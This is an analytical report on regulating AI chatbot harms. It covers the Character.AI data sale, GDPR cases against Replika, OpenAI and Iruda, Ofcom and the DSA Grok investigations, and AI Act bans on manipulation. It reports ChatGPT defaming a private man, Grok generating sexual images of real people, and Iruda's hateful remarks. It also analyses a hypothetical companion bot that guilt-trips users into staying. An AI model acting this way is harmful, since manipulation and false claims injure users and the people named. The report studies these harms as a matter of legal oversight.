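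On October 30 Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the rules for the sale, and he entered those rules on November 4. The next day the company filed a standard contract for buyers. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the contract contained none of the nine conditions. It also excluded investigations by attorneys general from its definition of a serious problem with the business, so a buyer probably could not back out because of one.

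They had more success with their request for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises a bankruptcy court on what a sale would mean for people's data. The US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, also said the case needed one. It called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and noted that the chatbot assured users it would not share their conversations without permission. The court ordered the appointment. North Carolina's attorney general said the ombudsman must report on privacy problems and propose protections before the company can sell anything, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The ombudsman can recommend limits on a sale, but the judge decides whether to impose them.

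On November 14 Character Technologies chose a lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been incorporated the day before. The bidder offered $10 million for the platform and its data. Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) explains that the deal needed a court order transferring the chats without asking users for consent again. The company also asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could reveal the backer's investment strategy.

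The coalition, which now includes 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected to the sale. It covered chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the data also included IP addresses and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. A buyer could therefore acquire a person's conversations about suicidal thoughts along with the company's risk score for that person.

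The states relied partly on Character.AI's privacy policy, in which the company had told users that it did not sell personal information "for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). They also argued that state law barred the sale of users' personal information and that nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards that companion-chatbot laws require. They asked the judge to reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, or at least to exclude children's conversations from the sale (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

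The judge approved the bidder on November 24, only after it named its backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The US Trustee's office and the ombudsman had opposed the bidder but withdrew their objections once they had the name. The public learned who was behind the bid, but the disclosure did not limit what the buyer could do with the data.

The company announced the results of the auction on December 2. Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, over three times its first offer, and Disney won a $20 million license to some of the company's intellectual property. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them. It rejected the description of the deal as a sale to a data buyer and said that adults'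 information would move with the platform so that they could keep their accounts and chat histories.

Leaving out the under-18 accounts is the biggest concession in the case so far. The states had publicly asked for it a week earlier, and their pressure very likely helped, though the company did not credit them. The change may protect fewer children than it seems to, because for years the service relied on the birthdate users entered, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 may count as an adult. The states had also asked for protection for chats that people wrote as minors, and some of those people are adults now.

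The buyer will also get the AI models. Kentucky alleges that the company used children's conversations to improve its model, and removing the accounts would not undo that training. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether it had the right to use the data. This seems sensible, though a long pause might reduce the assets' value and leave less for creditors.

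As of December 5, the court had not ruled on the sale. It has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company hopes to complete both deals around the end of the month. An earlier case gives the states limited encouragement. In June 2025, a coalition of 28 attorneys general sued to stop the genetic-testing company 23andMe from auctioning data about 15 million customers (Atkins, 2025, *States Sue To Block 23andMe From Selling DNA Data In Ch. 11*). Later that month, a bankruptcy judge approved a sale to a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder.

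### What became of the state investigations

Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments that are enforcing laws such as consumer protection statutes. The states can therefore continue to investigate Character Technologies, and Kentucky can still seek an injunction. To collect a penalty, however, the state would have to claim its money in the bankruptcy alongside other creditors.

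The states have not announced that they paused or closed their investigations. In October, the Illinois Attorney General described regulatory concerns as still "outstanding" and said the coalition would stay involved in the bankruptcy, where much of the effort seems to have moved. The company failed roughly two years after the lawsuit that prompted the multistate investigation, which had apparently produced no settlement or court order by then. An earlier settlement might have made the restrictions on minors binding before the platform went up for sale.

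Kentucky asked for an injunction that would also cover the company's successors. That could conflict with the sale, since a buyer in bankruptcy can usually acquire assets free of the seller's old liabilities. Smirks and Pangs would still have to obey state law in running the service, but a state might have to start a new investigation to prove a violation. Kentucky also sued the founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, personally, and the company's bankruptcy does not ordinarily protect them.

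The company has said that the records of under-18 users will not go to the buyer, but it did not explain in its announcement who will keep them or for how long. Deleting the records would protect the children's privacy, but it could also destroy some of the best evidence of what the chatbots told them, unless the states or the court make sure that someone preserves a copy first.

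## Data protection authorities

Data protection authorities, the regulators that enforce privacy law, have grounds to examine almost any chatbot because chatbots handle personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Personal data includes the conversations involved in the Character.AI sale, nearly everything else that people tell a companion chatbot, and false stories that a chatbot makes up about a named person. In the European Union, these authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also covers foreign companies that offer services, including free ones, to people in the EU.

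The best argument for these authorities is that they can act on a breach of privacy law without proving that it hurt anyone. If an app claims to exclude children but never checks users' ages, the authority doesn't need to find a child who was harmed. These authorities can also order a company to stop processing people's data while they investigate. A chatbot cannot answer without processing what the user types, so in practice the company has to shut the service down in that country.

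### Powers and duties under the GDPR

Article 58 of the GDPR lists an authority's powers. To investigate, it can:

- order a company to provide any information it needs
- obtain access to personal data, which can include chat logs and training data
- carry out data protection audits
- enter premises and inspect equipment, subject to procedural rules

To correct a problem, it can:

- issue a warning or a reprimand
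- order the company to comply with the law in a particular way and by a deadline
- order the correction or deletion of personal data
- restrict or ban processing, temporarily or permanently
- impose a fine, which for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher

The same maximum fine applies to a company that refuses access. The FTC has to ask a court to enforce its demands, while a European authority can impose a fine itself, and it is then up to the company to challenge it.

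Several GDPR duties can apply to intangible harm. A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, such as consent or a contract with the user, and must tell people clearly what it does with their data. It must build data protection into the design of its service, a duty Italy's authority has relied on to require age checks. It must also take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. Stricter rules cover information about health and sex life, and people tell companion chatbots a great deal about both.

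### Replika in Italy

On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the US company Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Luka promotes its companion app, Replika, as a way to improve mood and calm anxiety, and users can make their virtual friend a therapist or mentor. The Garante had opened the case on its own initiative after press reports and preliminary checks.

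The Garante set out its reasons in a later decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*. Luka's privacy policy did not specify the legal basis for each use of data, and a contract could not be the legal basis for using children's data. Luka did not check users' ages when they signed up or while they chatted. The Garante also objected that Replika gave replies that conflicted with the protection due to minors and other vulnerable people.

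Luka promptly blocked access from Italy. In June 2023 the Garante suspended its order on six conditions, including that Luka install an age gate and prevent children who failed it from trying again with a different birthdate. Luka also had to submit plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users flag inappropriate replies so that the chatbot would not repeat them. Luka reported that it had added a 24-hour lockout and software that asked users to confirm their age again if they said in a chat that they were minors. It also promised to end sexual conversations for users in Italy.

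The Garante also used its information power in April 2023, when it asked Luka what data Replika collected, whether conversations trained the system and whether the company had assessed the risks. Luka replied that it improved its model using snippets of conversation and users' reactions to messages, such as "love" or "dislike", after removing names and other identifiers. The question was about data, but the answer could also help an investigation of emotional dependence, since a model that learns from "love" reactions may learn to say whatever pleases the user.

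On April 10, 2025, the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that at the time of the block, Luka had not identified a legal basis for its data processing, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it did not verify users' ages, although it claimed to exclude minors. Technical tests showed that the newer age checks still had several weaknesses, according to the announcement of the fine, Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025). The Garante ordered Luka to comply with the GDPR and opened a separate investigation into how the company trains its model. According to the Garante, an appeal is pending.

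The block changed the service within weeks, while the fine took more than two years. The final findings were also narrower than the reasons for the block. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, summarized the case in *AI* (2025). The relevant provisions it lists cover legal basis, transparency, responsibility and design, but none deals specifically with what a chatbot says to a vulnerable person.

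Luka had also told the Garante that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands. The EDPB nevertheless lists the matter as a national case, which Italy could decide alone. The Garante's case against OpenAI later failed because of a dispute about the same kind of question.

### The €15 million fine against OpenAI

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there. In April the Garante lifted the order on conditions. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced age verification, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The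 Garante secured these changes to a product used by hundreds of millions of people without imposing a fine.

The investigation continued, and on November 2, 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for five breaches:

- It did not notify the Garante of the March 2023 data breach.
- It did not show that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it started using personal data.
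- Its privacy policy told people too little.
- It had no system for verifying users' ages.
- It did not run a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. None of the five findings depended on whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone.

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. On March 18, 2026, Rome's court of first instance annulled the whole decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court examined only the first ground, that the Garante had no authority to make the decision.

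### Why the lead-authority rule defeated the fine

Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a lead authority handles a company's cross-border cases in cooperation with the other authorities concerned. The lead is normally the authority of the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. If a company has no establishment in the EU, each national authority can act on its own territory. OpenAI had no recognized EU establishment when the Italian authority began its case, but had one before the authority finished.

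The court reasoned as follows:

1. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without an EU establishment. The Garante was therefore entitled to investigate, and it lawfully opened formal proceedings in January 2024.
2. On February 15, 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) notified OpenAI that it recognized OpenAI Ireland as the company's establishment. The DPC became the lead authority from that date.
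3. The GDPR does not expressly cover a company that gains an establishment partway through a case, so the court turned to an EDPB opinion from 2019. The opinion isn't binding law, but the court considered it authoritative guidance. Under it, pending cases move to the new lead authority, and only a final decision fixes which authority is competent.
4. The Garante had not reached a final decision by February 15, so it should have sent the case to Dublin. Its decision almost nine months later was unlawful.
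5. Since the Garante had no power to decide, the court had no need to consider OpenAI's other nine grounds, including its arguments about training data and age checks.

The judge therefore never ruled on whether ChatGPT had broken privacy law.

The Garante had anticipated part of this problem. It sent Ireland the breaches it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished before February 2024. It argued that the EDPB's opinion applied only to continuing breaches, because the EDPB had written that the question arose "mainly" with those. The court disagreed, because "mainly" leaves room for other cases. It also objected that an authority would have to decide whether a breach had ended, which is part of the merits, before it could know whether it had the power to decide the merits.

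The court found that none of the exceptions to the lead-authority rule applied. Those exceptions let a national authority handle a purely local case, act if the lead authority declines to, or take urgent provisional measures. The exception for urgent measures matters for chatbots because it lets a national authority act even against a company based in another EU country, using a temporary version of the emergency power that worked in 2023.

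This reasoning did not depend on OpenAI's motives. The company had emailed users that its Irish subsidiary would take over services in Europe, and ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* interpreted the move as an effort to reduce friction with regulators. The court made no finding about intent (PPC Land, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether Ireland can take over the case. The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm argues in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) that the case has only moved to Ireland, which will presumably take up the alleged breaches. Christakis and Monga doubt that Ireland can. They argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that a lead authority gets its power from the company's establishment, and that OpenAI's conduct at launch came before it had one. Italy would then lose its power to act, and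 no other authority would gain it.

The unreported data breach is the clearest example. The GDPR generally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach after learning of it. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains that this deadline passed before OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023. It is therefore hard to see what connects Ireland with the failure to report. The worry seems less serious for a missing legal basis or weak age checks, because the Irish regulator can examine the service as it operates now.

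Christakis and Monga also point to DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. Under the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could stop all those cases by getting an establishment recognized a month before the first fine. But the judgment does not bind courts in other countries, and the two lawyers think the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the question.

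The Garante could appeal to Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation. No report of an appeal had appeared by early December 2026.

### Ireland as lead authority

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has announced no decision on the breaches that Italy alleged. On December 4, 2026, the DPC said it had been in contact with global technology companies in recent weeks about AI agents and model training (Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026)). The inquiry it opened in February into sexualized Grok images concerns a different company.

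The DPC tends to prefer negotiation, which has produced some substantial changes. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and filters on the model's output. In August 2024 the DPC went to Ireland's High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both disputes concerned training data, so they didn't test whether the DPC would intervene because of what a chatbot said to a distressed user.

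Critics think the DPC is too lenient with companies that bring business to Ireland. According to PPC Land, 11 national authorities objected to its draft decision on WhatsApp's transparency, and the EDPB then required a much higher fine. The privacy group noyb says Ireland has collected only 0.6 percent of the fines it has announced against large companies. That is partly because of appeals, so the figure is a better measure of how long fines take to have an effect than of how willing the DPC is to impose them.

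Appeals are also a problem elsewhere. Days before the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million GDPR fine against Amazon because the regulator had not properly assessed whether the company was at fault. The court largely upheld the findings that Amazon had broken the law. An authority must show at least negligence before it can fine a company, even if it does not have to prove injury.

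AI is also adding to the authorities' workload. Contacts to the DPC rose 45 percent in 2025, largely because people were using language models to write complaints, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026). The same staff now have to divide their attention between complaints about serious harm and many more other letters.

### A false murder conviction as inaccurate data

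Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer correctly gave his hometown and number of sons, which made the false claims more dangerous because a neighbor could have recognized him.

The Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint for Holmen with Norway's data protection authority on March 20, 2025. Norway isn't in the EU but applies the GDPR. The complaint treats the defamatory story as inaccurate personal data, which helps Holmen because he doesn't have to show that anyone else read it or that he lost a job because of it. He told noyb that he feared what would happen if the story reached people in his town, but it can breach the accuracy rule even if it never does.

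OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes about people. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, a noyb lawyer rejected this as a defense, arguing that a company cannot spread false information and then add a "tiny disclaimer". The objection is persuasive, but the GDPR requires only reasonable steps to ensure accuracy, and what counts as accurate depends on the purpose of the processing. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT works by predicting likely words, so no reasonable step can make it accurate about every private person.

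It is harder to say what a correction would involve, because a language model has no record of Holmen that an engineer could edit. OpenAI can filter out answers about him, but this leaves the model unchanged and may also block true statements. In an earlier noyb case about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI said it could block information in this way but could not correct it.

noyb wants more than a block. It asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggested a fine. Fine-tuning may not be reliable, since a model that answers one question correctly can still repeat the falsehood when someone words the question differently.

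By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT that searches the web. noyb accepted that this made ChatGPT less likely to repeat the story, but the original conversation remained available through a permanent link. An authority could order OpenAI to delete that conversation without settling whether the model contains inaccurate data. Deletion would help Holmen but would not protect other people from false accusations in ChatGPT's output.

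noyb also tried to keep the case away from Ireland. It directed the complaint at OpenAI's US company and argued that the Dublin office, whose visible staff of 22 worked mostly in sales and customer support, had no real control over the model. In its view, OpenAI had probably opened the office to benefit from the DPC's "protection by inaction". The attempt failed, and by June 30, 2025, the DPC was the lead authority. noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after it filed the complaint.

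The date-of-birth complaint was handled similarly. noyb filed it in Austria in 2024, and the DPC passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Some complaints end sooner. In May 2025 the DPC recorded an amicable settlement of a Dutch complaint against OpenAI Ireland, after which the complainant withdrew it (Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025)). The settlement did not resolve what accuracy requires of a chatbot.

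### Iruda and the limits of privacy law

In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab about 103 million won, then roughly $93,000, over its companion chatbot Iruda, which had the persona of a 20-year-old student. The company had trained Iruda on private messages collected through its other apps without valid consent, including messages from children under 14. It had withdrawn Iruda that January after the chatbot made hateful remarks about minorities.

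The regulator acted quickly and established where the chatbot's language came from. But it penalized Scatter Lab for misusing data, and its case did not cover the chatbot's hateful remarks. If Scatter Lab had obtained valid consent for every message, Iruda could have said the same things without breaking those rules.

The main objection to relying on data protection authorities for psychological harm is that an app can cause such harm while complying with data protection law. A companion app can have a clear privacy policy, the user's consent as a valid legal basis, accurate data and an effective age check, and still make a lonely adult more isolated. An authority that investigated the app and found no fault would have learned a good deal about it but could do little about the isolation.

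The objection is weaker for children. Keeping a 13-year-old off an app designed for adult romance prevents psychological harm whether the legal reason is data protection or child safety. Italy's conditions for Replika included a way for users to report inappropriate replies, which is close to regulating content. The UK's authority also investigated Snap's My AI over risks to children's privacy.

Privacy law has one promising tool for adults too, which is the requirement that companies assess in advance any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Those risks can include distress and discrimination as well as financial loss. The Garante asked Luka about its assessment. An authority could ask whether a company had considered emotional dependence, what evidence it had used and why it thought its safeguards were sufficient. But the authority would need psychologists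 to judge the answers, and a company that had made a serious assessment might satisfy the law even if some users still came to harm.

Data protection authorities also cannot award compensation to injured users. The fines they impose go to the state, but the GDPR lets people claim damages for distress in court.

Privacy law applies to civic harms mainly when someone uses voters' data or makes false claims about a real person. After the New Hampshire robocalls, a European-style authority could have asked how the callers got people's phone numbers and whether they could lawfully imitate the president's voice. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for an election, privacy law's accuracy rule doesn't apply, because the error isn't about an identifiable person. The Dutch authority has nonetheless tested chatbots' voting advice.

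## Online safety regulators and the EU AI Act

Online safety regulators have a more direct mandate than privacy regulators because their job is to protect people from harmful material and badly designed services. Their main advantage is that they can step in early. In Britain and the EU, many online services have to assess and reduce the risks they create, and a poor assessment can break the law even if no user has been harmed.

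The argument is strongest for children and for sexual images, because legislators have already decided what companies must prevent. It is weaker for adults who grow dependent on a chatbot. Legislators also wrote most of these laws with social media in mind, so a regulator may first have to show that the law covers a chatbot.

### Australia's eSafety Commissioner

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can order a company to report on how it meets the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, a list of reasonable steps for keeping Australians safe. Courts cannot enforce the expectations, but a company must answer the order. Digital Watch's *Australia demands answers from AI chatbot providers over child safety* puts the maximum penalty for not answering at A$825,000 a day.

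On October 16, 2025, eSafety sent notices to four companion services: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. It asked about their age checks, safety staff, training data and testing, and how they handled users' prompts and the chatbots' replies. In March 2026, eSafety published a summary of what each company had done. The FTC's study, which began in September 2025, has not yet produced a report.

The answers covered July to September 2025. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports serious gaps:

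- None of the four services had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings or on users to state their own age.
- Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to help when a prompt referred to self-harm.
- Nomi and Chub AI employed nobody dedicated to safety or moderation.
- Nomi and Chub AI did not test all their models by trying to provoke dangerous replies, a method known as red-teaming.

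eSafety also asked how many user reports the companies had confirmed as breaches of their own terms. For self-harm, Character.AI counted 642 worldwide, Chai 28 and Nomi 2. These figures say little about which service is safest. Character.AI is much larger than the others, and Chub AI's terms did not mention self-harm, so it had no breaches to count.

All four services made changes. Chub AI withdrew from Australia. Character.AI introduced age checks there in early 2026 and removed chat from its version for under-18s. Chai began requiring a subscription for its companions, which may deter some children but isn't an age check, and Nomi promised further age assurance. Character.AI was also facing lawsuits and state investigations in the United States, so the Australian notice was probably only one of its reasons for the changes. The notices may have mattered more to the smaller companies, which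 had attracted less attention.

Australia has since added binding rules. Under its Age-Restricted Material Codes, a companion chatbot must either be unable to produce sexually explicit material or have appropriate age checks, and it must offer crisis and mental health information. According to eSafety, a company that ignores a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The codes apply to what the chatbot generates, even if only one person sees the conversation.

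The codes also extend beyond companion apps, which matters because children confide in ordinary assistants too. In eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, only 8 percent had ever used an AI companion, but 79 percent had used a companion or an assistant. Among those users, 22 percent had chatted about feelings or challenges in their lives and 20 percent had asked for mental health advice.

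The codes are much less useful against dependence because they deal with kinds of material, such as pornography and encouragement of self-harm. A chatbot that never produces either could keep a 13-year-old up talking every night without obviously breaking the codes.

### Ofcom and private conversations

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. It can legally require companies to provide information and fine those that do not answer accurately, completely and on time. The maximum fine for breaking the Act is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order broadband providers to block a site.

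Parliament wrote the Act mainly for services where one person posts something and other people come across it. In a private conversation with a chatbot, the company's software writes the words and nobody else sees them. In February 2026 Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not cover a chatbot at all if it meets three conditions:

1. People can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users.
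2. The chatbot does not search multiple websites or databases to answer.
3. It cannot generate pornography.

A companion app that meets all three conditions could encourage a teenager's despair for months without breaking the Act. If the app let users share their chats, the Act would cover the shared chats but not necessarily the private ones, because Ofcom decides whether the Act applies for each kind of content as well as for each service.

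Ofcom's one known case against a companion service concerns pornography. On January 15, 2026, it began investigating Novi, the company behind Joi.com, over whether the site used highly effective age checks and kept a written assessment of whether children could access it. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reports that the service has nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK. The case was still open in June. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) cites a duty that applies to services where users can encounter each other's content, so the case will not show whether Ofcom can act on a purely private chat. Novi could also satisfy the rules by keeping children out, without changing what its characters tell lonely adults.

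By January 2026, Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*. It fined one AI "nudification" site, which makes fake nude images of real people, for lacking robust age checks. Ofcom also said that month that Snapchat had improved its risk assessment after enforcement action.

Many companion apps come from small foreign companies, which are harder to control. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in October 2026 that Ofcom struggles to collect fines from overseas sites with no UK assets, and that it can start the court process for blocking a site only while the site is still breaking the law. In *Online Safety Act*, Griffiths (2026) suggested that the committee consider a new power to make a company take interim action in urgent cases. Italy's data protection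 authority already had a similar power when it stopped Replika within weeks.

Britain has closed part of the gap through criminal law. Since February 6, 2026, it has been a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, even if nobody shares it. This law does not cover a chatbot's harmful words. The technology secretary told Parliament in December 2025 that the government would look at how to regulate chatbots, and Ofcom said it was supporting that work.

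### The European Commission and the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these companies must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to mental health and elections, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can demand information, interview people, inspect premises and require explanations of how algorithms work. It can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

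The Commission has already applied these duties to psychological harm, though in a case about videos. On November 5, 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommendation system. When a user repeatedly watches videos about sadness or body image, the system treats this as interest and recommends more of them. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that this effect can harm the mental health of "vulnerable adults and minors". TikTok disputes the finding.

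This approach would suit a companion chatbot that learns to deepen a user's despair, because the Commission would only have to prove that the company had failed to study or reduce the risk, not that the chatbot had injured a particular person. But most companion apps have too few users to be covered. Even Character.AI's worldwide user numbers were far below the threshold. A purely private chatbot also may not count as a "platform", which the DSA defines as a service that spreads users' content to the public. The Commission is therefore best placed to act when a very large platform builds a chatbot into its own service, as X did with Grok.

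DSA cases are also slow. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 but did not announce preliminary findings about scam advertisements until December 3, 2026. Meta can now inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

### The Grok image investigations

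In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X used Grok to undress real people, including children, in photographs and put them in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children, which then spread on X.

Ofcom contacted X on January 5, 2026, and opened an investigation a week later. The Commission opened its own on January 26. Britain's data protection regulator followed on February 3, and the Irish and Californian inquiries began around the same time.

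In Britain, the gap for private conversations has led to an odd result. Ofcom could investigate images that Grok made on X, because users could share them there. It said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, although xAI's software might produce an identical picture in either place. For that service, Ofcom could only consider whether xAI needed better age checks for pornography.

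On October 14 Ofcom said it had moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law. It had found that some users who hadn't verified their age could still reach pornography on X. The company had since changed its systems, so Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) adds that Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok. The article also cites Reuters' finding that Grok had continued to make sexualized images of people even when users said those people had not consented.

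The Commission had not reached a decision by early December. Its case may depend on what X left out of its risk assessments. X has published three annual reports under the DSA, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, other large platforms would also have to assess their chatbots, which would probably help future users more than a fine.

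Vergnolle also warns that if the Commission cannot get results in this case, where the images are plainly illegal, it will struggle with disinformation and addictive design. The worry is reasonable, because the US administration is pressing European regulators to scale back DSA enforcement. The investigations have had some effect, since X changed its age checks before Ofcom ruled. But they began after the images had spread, even though X was already required to assess its risks.

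### Does a bot that pleads with users break the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems directly, so it covers private conversations with them. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, including manipulation (Article 5(1)(a)) and the exploitation of vulnerable people (Article 5(1)(b)). Both bans have applied since February 2, 2025.

Suppose a user tells a companion bot that it is time for bed. The bot replies that it will be alone and miserable, and begs the user to stay. It does this every night. To show unlawful manipulation under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator would need to establish five things:

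1. A company sold, launched or used an AI system. This is easy to show for a companion app.
2. The system used subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The plea isn't subliminal, because the user can read it. It could be deceptive, since the bot claims a loneliness that its maker has no good reason to think it feels. It also works through guilt, which looks manipulative. The company might answer that nobody designed the plea and that the model picked it up in training. That defense would be much weaker if staff had seen the pleas, noticed that they lengthened chats and kept them.
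3. The aim or effect was to distort the user's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. One plea that the user laughs off would not be enough. Because an effect is sufficient, the regulator would not need a memo in which the company admits its aim.
4. The user made a decision that they would not otherwise have made. The company's own data could help here, if it shows that people who received pleas stayed much longer than similar people who did not. Independent experiments on manipulation could help too.
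5. The practice caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to. Twenty more minutes of chat is not significant harm. Months of lost sleep or withdrawal from friends might be, because the Act's preamble includes psychological health and harms that build up over time.

The last point is an advantage over the FTC's unfairness test, which gives little weight to emotional effects. But the harm must still be significant, and the preamble protects ordinary lawful commercial practices such as advertising. A company would argue that a sentimental goodbye is no worse than a shop assistant's sales pitch.

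Article 5(1)(b) has a different test, which is easier to meet when the user is a child. The system must exploit a vulnerability that comes from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It must also aim to materially distort the person's behavior, or have that effect, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The regulator does not have to prove a deceptive technique or an impaired decision. A 13-year-old is clearly vulnerable because of age, but the regulator would still have to show that the bot exploited that vulnerability, for example by playing on a child's difficulty in telling an invented character's feelings from real ones.

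A lonely adult is a harder case because loneliness is not on the list. It might qualify as a "social situation", although the preamble's examples are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority. A serious depressive illness may count as a disability, but for an adult who is lonely but not ill, the ban on manipulation is probably the better choice.

The Commission published guidance on both bans in February 2025. It is not binding, but Paul, Weiss expects it to influence regulators and courts (*European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*). According to Freshfields' summary, one of the guidance's examples of deception is a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to impersonate a user's friend or relative. The pleading bot is a less clear case because the user may know that it is software. Since August 2, 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they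 are dealing with AI. That notice would weaken a claim that the bot posed as human, but a user can know that a character is artificial and still feel guilty about leaving it.

### Who enforces the bans

The Commission's AI Office enforces the bans when the same company makes both the chatbot and the general-purpose model behind it. It also covers AI built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other systems, and a separate EU supervisor handles those that EU institutions use. A national authority would therefore usually handle a companion app that uses another company's model. The European Commission acknowledges in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement depends on member states giving these authorities enough resources.

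The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An AI companion startup with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of at most €140,000, so it might worry more about an order to change or withdraw its product.

Penalties for these practices became available in August 2025, but the Commission says enforcement by the AI Office and national authorities began on August 2, 2026. It announced no case about manipulation or exploitation that day, but it opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel. It keeps submissions confidential, so a complaint about a companion bot could be pending without the public knowing.

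### What the 2026 amendments change

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments give the AI Office stronger powers to enforce the bans on manipulation and exploitation, whose wording is unchanged. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets AI Office officials demand information, enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal offices during an inspection. The AI Office can open an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint. If a national authority asks it to investigate a company, it has four months to say whether it will. Article 77 separately concerns access to documents for bodies that protect fundamental rights.

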